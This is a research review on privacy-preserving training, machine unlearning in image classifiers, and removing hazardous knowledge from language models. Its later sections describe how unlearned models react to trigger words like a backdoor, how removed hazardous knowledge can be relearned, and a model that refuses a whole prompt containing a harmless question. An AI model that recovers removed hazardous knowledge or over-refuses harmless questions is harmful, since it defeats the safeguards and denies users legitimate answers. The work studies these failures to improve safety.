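*Interpretable and Differentially Private Predictions* (2019) compared private and ordinary versions of a larger and a smaller network on pictures of clothing. Both privacy and network size affected the maps, but the comparison covered only two pictures.

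Retraining alone can change attribution maps considerably, and how much depends on the method and the network. The low scores that Manna and Sett found could therefore occur whether private training has a large effect, a small one or none. They are still a good reason not to use a private model's maps in place of the ordinary model's.

### Fine-tuning with a random output layer

There is better evidence that private fine-tuning can damage the features a network already has. Developers who adapt a pretrained network to a new task usually give it a new output layer with random weights. *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2025) shows that privately training all the layers at once can distort the pretrained features, because the random output layer does not fit them.

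A linear network shows how this happens. Suppose the network computes features from an image x and adds them up with output weights v. With a squared-error loss, the update to the weights that compute feature k is proportional to

error × vₖ × x

Suppose one feature responds to fluid in the lungs and another to a metal token, and their random output weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The first update then changes the token feature nine times as much as the fluid feature, regardless of which is more useful. If the developers first train only the output layer, the weights might become 0.9 and 0.1, so later updates would mostly improve the fluid feature. Those updates would also be smaller because the errors would have shrunk. Privacy noise disturbs the features directly, and presumably also slows the output layer's learning, which prolongs the mismatch between the weights and the features' usefulness.

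The idea comes from research on ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) argues that fine-tuning changes the features more for images like the new training data than for other images, so an output layer fitted to the training data does badly on those other images. Even with early stopping, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on shifted data, against 67.1% for training only the output layer. This advantage depends on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning did better on one shifted test, by 71% to 66%.

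The 2024 version of the paper by Ke and colleagues compares three fine-tuning methods. Each used ten passes through the data, and the two-stage method used five to train the output layer and five to train the whole network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, is a set of small photographs.

| Network and data | Noise level | Output layer only | Output layer first, then all | All layers from the start |
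|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 82.4 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 61.1 | 66.1 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 30.9 |
| MobileNet-v3, STL-10 | 0 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| MobileNet-v3, STL-10 | 0.5 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| MobileNet-v3, STL-10 | 5.0 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 43.6 |

Without noise, training everything from the start worked best for both networks. With moderate noise, training the output layer first worked better, by almost 13 points for ResNet-50 at a noise level of 0.3. With heavy noise, keeping the pretrained features frozen worked best. Ke and colleagues had predicted this order from their analysis of two-layer networks.

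These accuracies don't isolate the effect of the random output layer, because the two-stage method also trained the inner layers for only half as many passes. Less noise therefore reached the features, which may explain part of the method's advantage. Careful tuning may also prevent much of the damage from noise. *Why Does Private Fine-Tuning Resist Differential Privacy Noise?* measured how well the features at each layer separated the classes in networks pretrained on ImageNet. Noise could degrade the features badly under poor settings, but had a limited effect under well-chosen ones, even with strict privacy.

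Manna and Sett used the same learning rate and batch size for private and ordinary training, so distortion may have contributed to the differences they found. Their ordinary networks presumably also began with a random output layer. Training the output layer first in both kinds of network and then comparing the maps again would help show how much distortion matters.

### What a doctor or auditor can conclude

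Suppose an auditor approves an ordinary classifier because its explanation maps highlight the lungs. If the hospital then retrains it, with or without privacy protection, the auditor should examine the new model because the old maps may not describe it. If the bright area moves from the lung to a corner of the scan, a doctor has reason to investigate, but the map alone can't show that the model now relies on a metal token there.

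Manna and Sett suggest keeping the ordinary model, releasing only its diagnosis and a noisy version of its map, and having a physician check both. The physician they consulted found some of these maps useful. But Manna and Sett set the noise to hide differences of up to 16 pixels, while removing one patient from the training data could change the whole map, so their method protects training records much less than DP-SGD does. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, points out that DP-SGD protects the people in the training data, but not a new patient whose scan an attacker tries to reconstruct from the explanation.

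To test whether private training changes the maps, researchers could train several private and several ordinary networks from different seeds. They could then check whether the maps from a private and an ordinary network differ more than the maps from two ordinary networks. Comparing regions may work better than comparing pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that correlations between models' rankings of image regions stayed fairly stable across seeds, even though the maps can vary.

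To show that private training really changes how much a network relies on the token, researchers would have to edit the token out of the scans. If removing it changed the private networks' outputs consistently more than the ordinary networks', private training would have increased their reliance on it.

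## Deleting training data from an image classifier

Private training limits how much a model can learn from any one record, while unlearning tries to remove what a model has already learned. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) show in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that deleting data can require adding a feature the original model never had, as well as removing features, and that common unlearning methods can fail to add it.

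### The retrained reference

The forget set is the part of the training data that the developers want to delete, and the retain set is the rest. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining with another random seed gives a slightly different model, so the target of unlearning is a distribution of models. Under the usual formal definition, given in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), any set of models should be about as likely to contain the result of unlearning as the result of retraining. This definition has the same form as differential privacy.

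Under this target, the model should lose only the extra ability it gained from training on the deleted examples, so it may still classify them correctly. If a photographer withdraws ten pictures of mallards and thousands of others remain, a retrained model will still recognise most of the ten. Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of removal "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour using some examples of it, a common aim with language models. If the forget set contains every example of a class, untraining and unlearning are equivalent.

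Researchers usually compare the unlearned model with the retrained one on four scores: accuracy on the forget set, accuracy on the retain set, accuracy on new test data, and the success of a membership inference attack, an attempt to tell whether an example was in the training data. The average gap is the mean of the absolute differences between the two models' scores. These scores describe the model's behaviour immediately after unlearning, but developers often train a model further afterwards.

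### Same outputs, different features

Two models can reach the same outputs from different features, and further training of the output layer can then drive them apart.

In an invented example, the retrained model has a feature that equals 1 for every water bird and another that equals 1 for a mallard and −1 for a gull. Its output layer gives the water-bird feature a weight of 1 and the mallard-or-gull feature a weight of 0. The unlearned model has only the water-bird feature, also with a weight of 1, so both models output 1 for a mallard and 1 for a gull.

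Suppose a developer makes one update to lower the output for the mallard, changing each weight in proportion to its feature's value. With a step of 0.1, the retrained model's weights become 0.9 and −0.1, and the unlearned model's only weight becomes 0.9. The retrained model then outputs 0.8 for the mallard and 1.0 for the gull, while the unlearned model outputs 0.9 for both.

Dolgova and colleagues prove the general rule. Suppose two models agree on every picture, and each gets one update of its output layer on picture i, with learning rate η and error signal g. Their outputs for picture j then differ by

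η × g × [φᵤ(i)·φᵤ(j) − φᵣ(i)·φᵣ(j)]

Here φᵣ(i) is the list of feature values that the retrained model computes for picture i, and φᵤ(i) is the unlearned model's list. The dot product measures how similar a model's features are for the two pictures. If g is never zero, this similarity must be the same in both models for every pair of pictures. Otherwise, the models will disagree after an update on at least one of the pictures.

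How far the models diverge depends on g. If both models already classify a picture correctly and confidently, g is close to zero and the update hardly separates them. For deleted pictures that both models now get wrong, g is large, so the result matters most when someone trains on the deleted data again.

### A deletion that requires a new feature

Dolgova and colleagues built artificial data on which a retrained model learns a feature that the original model lacks. Each example has a shortcut input s and two other inputs, z₁ and z₂. The XOR rule gives one label if z₁ and z₂ have the same sign and the other label if their signs differ, so neither input predicts the label on its own. In the table, p is the share of the data in the forget set and c is the strength of the shortcut.

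| | Share of data | Label | Shortcut input s | Size of z₁ and z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 1 − p | Follows the XOR rule | c × label | √p |
| Forget set | p | Reverses the XOR rule | c × label | √(1 − p) |

The model's output is

a × s + ½(u·z)² − ½(v·z)²

Training adjusts the shortcut weight a and the pairs of weights u and v. The squared terms can represent the XOR rule because z₁z₂ is a difference of two squares, ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)².

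On the full data, the retain set and the forget set pull the weights u and v in opposite directions. The strength of each pull is the set's share of the data times the squared size of its inputs. If the forget set is 5% of the data, this is 0.95 × 0.05 for the retain set and 0.05 × 0.95 for the forget set, so the pulls cancel exactly. The weights u and v stay at their starting values and only the shortcut weight grows. The XOR feature's strength, meaning the variance it accounts for in the model's internal activity, stays at zero.

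Once the forget set is removed, nothing counteracts the retain set's effect on the weights. The shortcut weight grows at a rate independent of its size, while u and v grow at rates proportional to their sizes. The XOR feature therefore eventually overtakes the shortcut, and the ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength goes to zero as retraining continues.

This proves that a small deletion can change which feature a model learns, but the example is extreme. Although the forget set may be only 5% of the data, its XOR inputs are more than four times as large as those in the retain set. The shortcut also predicts the label perfectly in both sets, so relying on it does no harm until the data change.

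The switch can also take extremely long. By the proof's formulas, with 5% deleted and both c and the starting weights equal to 1, the XOR feature contributes more to the output than the shortcut only after about 10⁶⁹ units of training time, where one unit is 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. With a much weaker shortcut, c = 0.1, it takes about 50 units. The result need not conflict with the earlier proof that a perfectly correlated linear shortcut dominates an XOR signal, since that proof concerns a different network and the shortcut can dominate here for any realistic length of training.

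### Random labels and gradient ascent

Random-label unlearning continues training from the original model but gives every example in the forget set a new random label at each step. Because these labels carry no information, the loss is lowest when the output for the deleted examples is zero. In those examples the shortcut and the XOR feature point to opposite labels, so the model can reach zero by balancing them. Training weakens the shortcut and strengthens the XOR feature until their contributions cancel, and then has no reason to go further. The ratio falls towards the limit

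shortcut strength ÷ XOR strength = (1 − p) / 2p

The limit is 9.5 with 5% deleted and 49.5 with 1% deleted. In the 5% case, for a retained example, where the XOR inputs are smaller, the shortcut contributes 19 times as much to the output as the XOR feature does.

Adding ordinary training on the retain set doesn't change the limit. Both features predict the retained labels, so this training lets both grow while the random labels keep them in balance.

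Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, which lowers the shortcut weight and strengthens the XOR feature. It eventually reaches the retrained model's ratio, but this can take almost as long as retraining. With 5% deleted and c = 1, the formula that Dolgova and colleagues derive for long training gives a time of about 31% of retraining if the starting weights are 1, and about 90% if they are 0.1. Each step uses only the forget set, so gradient ascent may still need less computation. If it continues too long, the shortcut weight becomes negative, and a developer without a retrained model to compare against has no direct way to tell when to stop.

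### Missing and extraneous features

To see whether real networks also miss the retrained features, Dolgova and colleagues had to compare networks from separate training runs, so they trained 20 with different seeds. For each network, they used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how its last layer of features varied across a set of pictures. They then grouped similar patterns from different networks. Each group counts as one feature, and its strength w is the average variance its patterns account for.

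Suppose R is a reference set of networks and M is the set to compare with it. For each feature in R, ρ is its highest correlation with any of the main patterns in M. The penalty d for a poor match and the feature discrepancy D are

d = √(1 − min(1, ρ/γ)²)

D(R, M) = √(sum of w²d²) ÷ √(sum of w²)

where γ is the correlation at which a match counts as complete. For example, suppose R has two features with strengths 4 and 3. If M matches the stronger one completely and the weaker one with a correlation of 0.6γ, the penalties are 0 and 0.8, and D is 2.4 ÷ 5 = 0.48.

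If the retrained networks are the reference, D measures missing features, which retraining produces and unlearning does not. If the unlearned networks are the reference, it measures extraneous features, which are present after unlearning but not after retraining. A two-sided version combines both. In experiments on real pictures, the original and retrained networks differed about equally in the two directions, so the retrained networks lacked some of the original features and had some new ones.

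These features are statistical patterns without names such as "fin" or "water". D shows whether a network encodes them, not whether its output depends on them. It is also a lenient measure, because a match in one network out of 20 is enough, and a matched feature adds nothing to D even if it has become much weaker.

Comparing whole sets of networks shows how much two ordinary training runs differ, a question that Manna and Sett's study of X-ray explanations left open. A more common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives one similarity score for a pair of networks. For ResNet-56, a small image network, the retrained networks differed so much from each other that one unlearning method scored as high on CKA as an independent retraining run, or slightly higher.

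### Eight methods on CIFAR-100

The main experiment used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Dolgova and colleagues deleted 20 of the classes, one from each of 20 broader groups, and tested eight unlearning methods:

- Influence Unlearning estimates how the deleted examples affected the weights and reverses that effect.
- Representation Unlearning alters the network's internal features directly.
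- Local Teacher Distillation replaces the labels of the deleted examples with the predictions of a small network trained on similar retained ones.
- NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
- SalUn uses random labels but updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set.
- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone.
- AMUN is a form of adversarial unlearning.
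- Random Labels works as described above.

They then froze each network and trained a new output layer on Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The missing-feature scores in the table are for these photographs.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Missing features | Flowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0 | 90.29% |
| Influence Unlearning | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
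| Representation Unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 65.4% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random Labels | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

The original network's accuracy on the flowers was 89.71%, so retraining without the 20 classes did not reduce it. The unlearned networks were mostly less accurate, and accuracy tended to fall as the number and strength of missing features rose. NegGrad+ is the main exception, with more missing features than SalUn but higher accuracy.

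The standard scores partly predicted this. Influence Unlearning clearly fails on them because it still classifies every deleted picture correctly. Among the other seven methods, those with lower test accuracy also tended to do worse on flowers. But Random Labels and Local Teacher Distillation differed by ten points on flowers, even though they were within one point of each other on both forget and test accuracy.

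Part of the loss may be general damage. All the ViT-Tiny networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet, which probably supplied many of the features useful for flowers. Every method except Influence Unlearning used a learning rate at least twice that of the original fine-tuning, so these methods may have distorted the pretrained features, as private fine-tuning can. However, Dolgova and colleagues also report the same broad pattern for ResNet-56, trained on CIFAR-100 for 200 passes with no mention of pretraining. Pretraining also makes the reference less clean, since ImageNet-21k may well contain pictures of the deleted classes.

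### Relearning the deleted data

Influence Unlearning transfers well but fails to forget because it leaves the network's features almost unchanged. A new output layer can still use them to distinguish one flower from another, and also to distinguish the deleted classes.

To test this, Dolgova and colleagues froze the features and trained a new output layer on the retain set plus half of the forget set, then measured accuracy on the whole forget set. Influence Unlearning and the original network clustered together, apart from the other methods, which is consistent with both having kept features that made the deleted classes easy to recover. Among the other methods, those with a larger two-sided discrepancy on the deleted pictures also tended to differ more from the retrained network in accuracy, some scoring higher and others lower.

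Representation Unlearning came closest to the retrained reference on the three standard accuracy scores, but it had the largest feature discrepancy on the deleted pictures and one of the largest accuracy gaps after relearning. Training a new output layer on the retain set alone would not have revealed this, because all eight methods scored about 0% on the forget set in that test. An output layer trained without examples of a deleted class does not learn to predict it.

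A network can relearn a class quickly even if the deletion succeeded. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) deleted one class from CIFAR-10 and trained a probe on the last layer of features to recognise all ten classes. The probe's accuracy on the deleted class was 92.5% after random-label unlearning and 77.4% on a network retrained without that class. When they deleted one class from CIFAR-100, accuracy on that class was higher for the retrained network (85.2%) than for the original (75.0%). Features learned from other classes can evidently describe the deleted one too, so the probe's accuracy is evidence of failed deletion only if it is higher than on a retrained network.

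An unlearned network can sometimes regain its accuracy on deleted examples without seeing them again. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues had ResNet-18s unlearn some unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. Afterwards, accuracy on those pictures was around 50%, about the same as for a network retrained without them. Further training on only the retain set, which contains none of the deleted pictures, then raised accuracy on them to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods, while the retrained network stayed at 50%. The recovery must therefore have come from traces that unlearning had left in the weights.

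When the deleted pictures showed typical aeroplanes, unlearned and retrained networks behaved much the same, presumably because the remaining aeroplane pictures are enough for a network to classify them. Networks whose weights stayed closer to the original weights also recovered the deleted pictures more easily, which agrees with the results for Influence Unlearning.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, checked whether such differences exceed the normal variation between training runs. They deleted one class from CIFAR-10, retrained ten ResNet-18s without it, and used six measures of internal similarity to compare these networks with those produced by seven unlearning methods. Six methods fell outside the normal range on every measure, and the seventh fell outside it on four. Another retrained network stayed within the range on five measures and gave an unclear result on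 the sixth.

Yong and colleagues then trained the networks further on five pictures from the deleted class. Seven of the ten retrained networks regained 90% accuracy on that class, after 44 to 48 passes through the data. Networks unlearned with the SSD method took 25 to 35 passes and stayed more accurate on the other classes. Those unlearned with SCRUB took four or five, but their accuracy on the other classes fell to 0%, so they had probably begun to give the same answer for everything. Those unlearned with a third method, Amnesiac, didn't recover within the time allowed. Unusual internal features therefore don't always make deleted data easier to relearn.

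### Restoring the missing features

A correlation across eight methods can't show that the missing features caused the loss of accuracy, so Dolgova and colleagues also changed the features directly. They computed the missing patterns with a retrained network and added them as extra inputs to the unlearned network's output layer. They then subtracted the extraneous patterns from the unlearned network's activity. They made these corrections in four stages, from about a quarter of the discrepancy to all of it, and trained a new output layer at each stage.

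With SalUn, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a set of pet photographs, but adding the same number of random features did not. In the relearning test, replacing extraneous features with missing ones brought accuracy much closer to that of the retrained network. Replacing them with random features helped less, and with AMUN it moved accuracy further from the retrained network's. Restoring the missing features also helped with NegGrad+ and Local Teacher Distillation. The relearning results held on deleted pictures that the researchers had not used to construct the changes.

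This is much better evidence than the correlation, but the random control is fairly weak. Each random feature was a random combination of the unlearned network's activity, which the output layer could already compute, whereas the restored features added new information from a more accurate network. The control rules out the number of inputs as the explanation, but features from any good network, including the original one, might have helped with flowers just as much. A stronger control would add retrained features that the unlearned network already had.

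### Damage to similar pictures

Unlearning can also make the model less accurate on images that nobody asked to delete. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) describes localized collateral forgetting, in which the model loses accuracy compared with one retrained from scratch, and the loss is concentrated on images whose features resemble those of the deleted images.

Linear regression shows why this happens. One step of gradient ascent on a deleted example x_f adds a multiple of x_f to the weights. The prediction for another example x_q therefore changes by

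2η × (error on x_f) × (x_q · x_f)

If the two examples have no features in common, the dot product is zero and nothing changes. Dolgova and Stich prove that, with enough data, the average excess squared error on a retained example grows with the square of this overlap. This error is therefore nine times as large at an overlap of 0.9 as at 0.3.

They derive a similar result for random labels in logistic regression. Further training on the whole retain set can restore agreement with the retrained model on the retained examples, but not necessarily on new examples that resemble the deleted ones.

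To test this on real images, they deleted half of the CIFAR-100 couch images from a ResNet-56. The last two columns of the table cover couch images that were not deleted.

| Method | Test accuracy, all classes | Accuracy on retained couches | Accuracy on test couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 72.1% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Influence Unlearning | 71.5% | 74.6% | 32.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% |
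| Random Labels | 67.9% | 88.2% | 50.2% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 70.8% | 97.4% | 43.0% |

Influence Unlearning had the second-smallest average gap on the four standard scores. Its test accuracy was only 0.6 points below that of retraining overall, but 17.6 points below on couches. Couches are one class in a hundred, so that loss lowers the overall score by less than 0.2 points. For most methods, accuracy on test couches varied by several points between runs, but the losses for Influence Unlearning and gradient ascent are too large to be explained by this variation. Random Labels did worse than retraining on the retained couches but not on the test couches, so a loss of accuracy on retained pictures does not always extend to new ones.

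Dolgova and Stich designed Local Teacher Distillation to reduce this damage. It trains a small teacher network on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones, so the teacher's predictions for the deleted couches should resemble those of a retrained model. The retrained network classified 47.4% of the deleted couches correctly, and Local Teacher Distillation came closest with 53.4%. When the teacher learned from randomly chosen retained pictures instead, the figure was 20.0%. But in the later CIFAR-100 experiment, the method still lacked some of the retrained features and lost almost five points on flowers.

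### Small networks and a costly reference

All these experiments used small image classifiers, and the size of the effect varied. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, most of the unlearned ViT-Tiny networks stayed close to the original features, and the methods differed little. The feature discrepancy is more useful for research than for everyday checks, because computing it requires a set of retrained networks, and a developer who can retrain even once doesn't need approximate unlearning. For large language models, retraining is seldom practical.

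In the experiment closest to the problem of spurious backgrounds, Dolgova and colleagues deleted blue-bordered pictures of fish and aquatic mammals, and green-bordered pictures of trees and flowers, from CIFAR-100. The deleted pictures made up only 4.64% of the training set. The unlearned ResNet-56s again differed from the retrained ones, and correcting SalUn's features again brought its later behaviour closer to that of retraining. But the discrepancy does not show which features are missing, and the reported tests did not include fish on green backgrounds or trees on blue ones, so it is unclear whether unlearning, or even retraining, made the networks rely less on border colour.

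## Removing hazardous knowledge from language models

Developers of language models often want to remove a whole area of knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, whereas researchers in the image experiments deleted particular pictures. A widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), barely changes the model's scores on ordinary questions. But a single word from the removed subject can make the model get a harmless question wrong.

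### The two-term loss

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU trains the model on "forget" text about the hazardous subject, such as research papers, and "retain" text about other subjects, usually Wikipedia articles.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. This list is the layer's activity. RMU chooses one layer and minimises

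loss = α_f × average over forget text of ‖z − cu‖² + α_r × average over retain text of ‖z − z₀‖²

Here z is the layer's activity in the model being trained, and z₀ is the original model's activity on the same text. The vector u has a fixed, randomly chosen direction, and c sets its length. The first term trains the model to produce the same meaningless activity for all hazardous text, which leaves later layers little information about what the text contains. The second term trains the model to keep its original activity on other text. The weights α_f and α_r set the balance between the two terms.

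This works well by the usual scores. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reproduce the original results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. RMU lowered its accuracy on dangerous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy on virology, one of those subjects, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, but some of that loss may be intended because virology overlaps with the hazardous material.

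### Learning words instead of hazards

The training loss does not separate the dangerous content of a text from the words around it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) discusses unlearning in general and notes that the training penalises irrelevant tokens in the forget text along with the relevant ones.

A simplified calculation shows which words are most at risk. Suppose the model could set the activity for each word separately. The best choice for a word is then a weighted average of z₀ and the random vector, and the share of the way it moves towards the random vector is

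α_f × p_f ÷ (α_f × p_f + α_r × p_r)

where p_f and p_r are the word's frequencies in the forget and retain text. With α_f = 1 and α_r = 1,200, a word that is equally common in both moves less than 0.1% of the way. A word that is 1,200 times as common in the forget text moves halfway. A word that never appears in the retain text moves all the way, whether or not it has anything to do with the danger.

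"SARS-CoV-2" is such a word in the experiments below. It appears often in the forget text but not in the retain text, which comes from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles from 2016, four years before the virus was named.

In a real network, activations depend on context, so RMU could in principle teach the model to recognise hazardous passages. But the model can also reach a low loss by reacting to individual words, such as the virus name, which is probably easier to learn. The name is then a spurious feature, just as water is when an image classifier uses it to identify a mallard.

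### One wrong answer replaced by a virus name

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) took MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2". (Their sample prompt has "SARS-CoV-19", so the exact wording is uncertain.) This should make the questions easier, since the virus name is an absurd answer to a question about, for instance, a compressed facial nerve. The original Zephyr-7B improved slightly, from 58.4% to 59.8%.

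They tested RMU and two variants, along with six methods that train on the model's outputs instead of its internal activity. Among those six, NPO lowers the probability of the hazardous text, and DPO trains the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know". KL and MSE are two ways to keep the model close to the original on the retain text. The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy. The last column shows accuracy with the remedy that Dang and colleagues propose.

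| Model and method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with virus name | With virus name, after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO+KL | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, DPO+MSE | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 31.4 | 60.3 | 34.4 | 47.3 |
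| Mistral-7B, RMU | 31.7 | 58.2 | 27.2 | 42.2 |

Zephyr-7B lost accuracy under all nine methods when the virus name appeared, and under some it fell to about the level of guessing. This is plausibly because the model uses the activity at every earlier token to choose its answer, so disrupted activity in one option can disturb the whole choice.

Thaker and colleagues had already run this test on Zephyr-7B, leaving out questions with "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the virus name might be a correct answer. They found a larger effect, with RMU's accuracy falling by 28%, to near chance. The strength of the unlearning may explain the difference, since Dang and colleagues found that accuracy with the virus name tended to fall as they increased c.

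The result for the other methods is less certain. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) also used Zephyr-7B, but drew the replacement at random from a long list of terms in the forget text. RMU's score again fell, from 61.0% to 49.7%, while NPO+KL's rose from 57.6% to 59.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that NPO makes the model less likely to produce the forgotten terms, so the model rules them out as answers more easily. That doesn't explain why NPO+KL did so badly in the other study. The choice of word may matter, since Dang and colleagues found that phrases more typical of the hazardous documents did more harm. The training settings also differed. The single-word failure is well established for RMU, but for NPO it seems to depend on details that nobody has isolated.

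### The comparison with a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning does much the same by accident. The forget text corresponds to the planted examples, its words to the trigger, and the random vector to the response the attacker wants. This would explain why the model does well on ordinary questions, which don't contain the trigger.

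A backdoor of this kind should push the activity in one fixed direction, towards the random vector, but their theorem assumes that the word adds small random noise centred on zero. The measured changes in activity were indeed centred near zero. This could still be consistent with a fixed push if most tokens in a question hardly change and the few at or after the virus name change a lot. Measuring how far the activity at those tokens moves towards the random vector would test this more directly.

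The reaction also strengthens gradually as the replacement phrase gets longer. Zephyr-7B with RMU scored 52.7% when the replacement was a two-word phrase typical of the hazardous documents, and 48.3%, 44.6% and 41.8% with phrases of four, eight and sixteen words.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for a trigger in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They removed facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from a small Llama model. After RMU, the model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" and ignored lower-case "challenger". Asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the original model correctly answered L, while the RMU model repeated the word "Answer" over and over. The question requires no facts about the shuttle, so the word itself must have caused the failure.

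### A remedy that adds noise

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called random noise augmentation, which adds fresh random noise to the original model's activity on the retain text during training. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those that a forgotten word causes. It raised accuracy with the virus name in every row of the table, although only DPO+MSE and Adaptive RMU came close to the original model's accuracy. It did not help RMU on Zephyr-7B when the replacement was a longer phrase. With four words, for example, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 47.5%.

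The remedy makes the model forget somewhat less hazardous knowledge. WMDP accuracy rose from 28.2% to 29.8% for RMU on Zephyr-7B, and from 27.9% to 33.2% for NPO+KL on Llama-3-8B. The removed knowledge also tended to come back more easily with further training. Scores on eight other tests changed by at most 2.6 points. Developers have to find the right amount of noise by trial and error, and the reported results are for the best setting, so they probably overstate the remedy's performance a little.

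It is not obvious why the noise helps RMU. The average squared distance to a noisy target is the squared distance to the clean target plus a constant, so on average the noise doesn't change what the second term of the loss rewards. It can only make individual updates more erratic, which may simply weaken the unlearning, and weak unlearning protects harmless questions. When Dang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, NPO+MSE scored 58.7% with the virus name, but it also scored 51.9% on WMDP, so it had unlearned almost nothing. A fair test would compare RMU with noise to a milder version of RMU that has the same WMDP accuracy.

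### Why separate scores miss the failure

Most tests of unlearning use one set of questions about the forgotten subject and another about unrelated subjects, which covers only two of the four possible combinations.

| | Contains words typical of the subject | Does not contain them |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous question | Usual forget set | Seldom tested |
| Harmless question | Seldom tested | Usual retain set |

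A model that reacts only to the words in a question can score perfectly on both usual test sets, just as a Waterbirds classifier that looks only at the background can score perfectly when tested only on water birds on water and land birds on land. The hazardous questions these sets leave out matter too. After RMU, Peleg and colleagues' model revealed 4% of the facts about the Challenger disaster when questions named it, but 80% when they added questions that referred to it indirectly.

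Even a filter in front of the model can pass the usual tests by using a shortcut. Thaker and colleagues examined ECO, which trains a classifier to detect hazardous questions and corrupts those questions before they reach the model. The testing software put a line naming the topic above every question, and the harmless topics generally had "college" in their names. The classifier relied on that word. When the line was removed, its accuracy fell from 100% to 37%, worse than guessing.

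Thaker and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, to ask about a forgotten author and a retained one in the same prompt. In their example, a retrained reference model made up an answer about the forgotten author and answered correctly about the retained one. A model unlearned with DPO refused the whole prompt, and one using ECO answered both questions as if nothing had been forgotten. Across the dataset, DPO and ECO both did much worse on the retained author when the prompt also asked about a forgotten one. Gradient ascent was much more stable but started from a lower score.

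Hu and colleagues extended this to four datasets. They measured how much of the original model's answer to a harmless question also appeared in the unlearned model's answer. For gradient ascent on the WMDP questions, the overlap fell from 0.23 when they asked the harmless question alone to 0.06 when they paired it with a hazardous one. Unlearning may not explain all of this drop. The original model may also word its answers differently or answer more briefly when given two questions, and they don't report the same overlap for the original model on paired questions.

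The virus-name test avoids this problem because it includes the original model as a control and the right answer never changes, but it is rather artificial. Hu and colleagues give the more natural example of asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon. Such questions are closer to what a doctor might ask, but it is harder to say what a model that has forgotten about the weapon should still know about the medicine.

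### Newer methods and filtered training data

Newer methods can have the same problem if their training data don't make clear where forgetting should stop. Peleg and colleagues first used several methods to train models on direct questions about the Challenger disaster. The retain set consisted of questions about other space missions and related topics. The table shows the percentage of harmless questions that each model then answered correctly.

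| Method | General knowledge | "Challenger" in other contexts | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86 | 70 | 44 |
| RMU | 84 | 56 | 0 |
| NPO | 85 | 58 | 16 |
| JensUn (2025) | 88 | 64 | 0 |
| JensUn++ (2026) | 87 | 70 | 0 |

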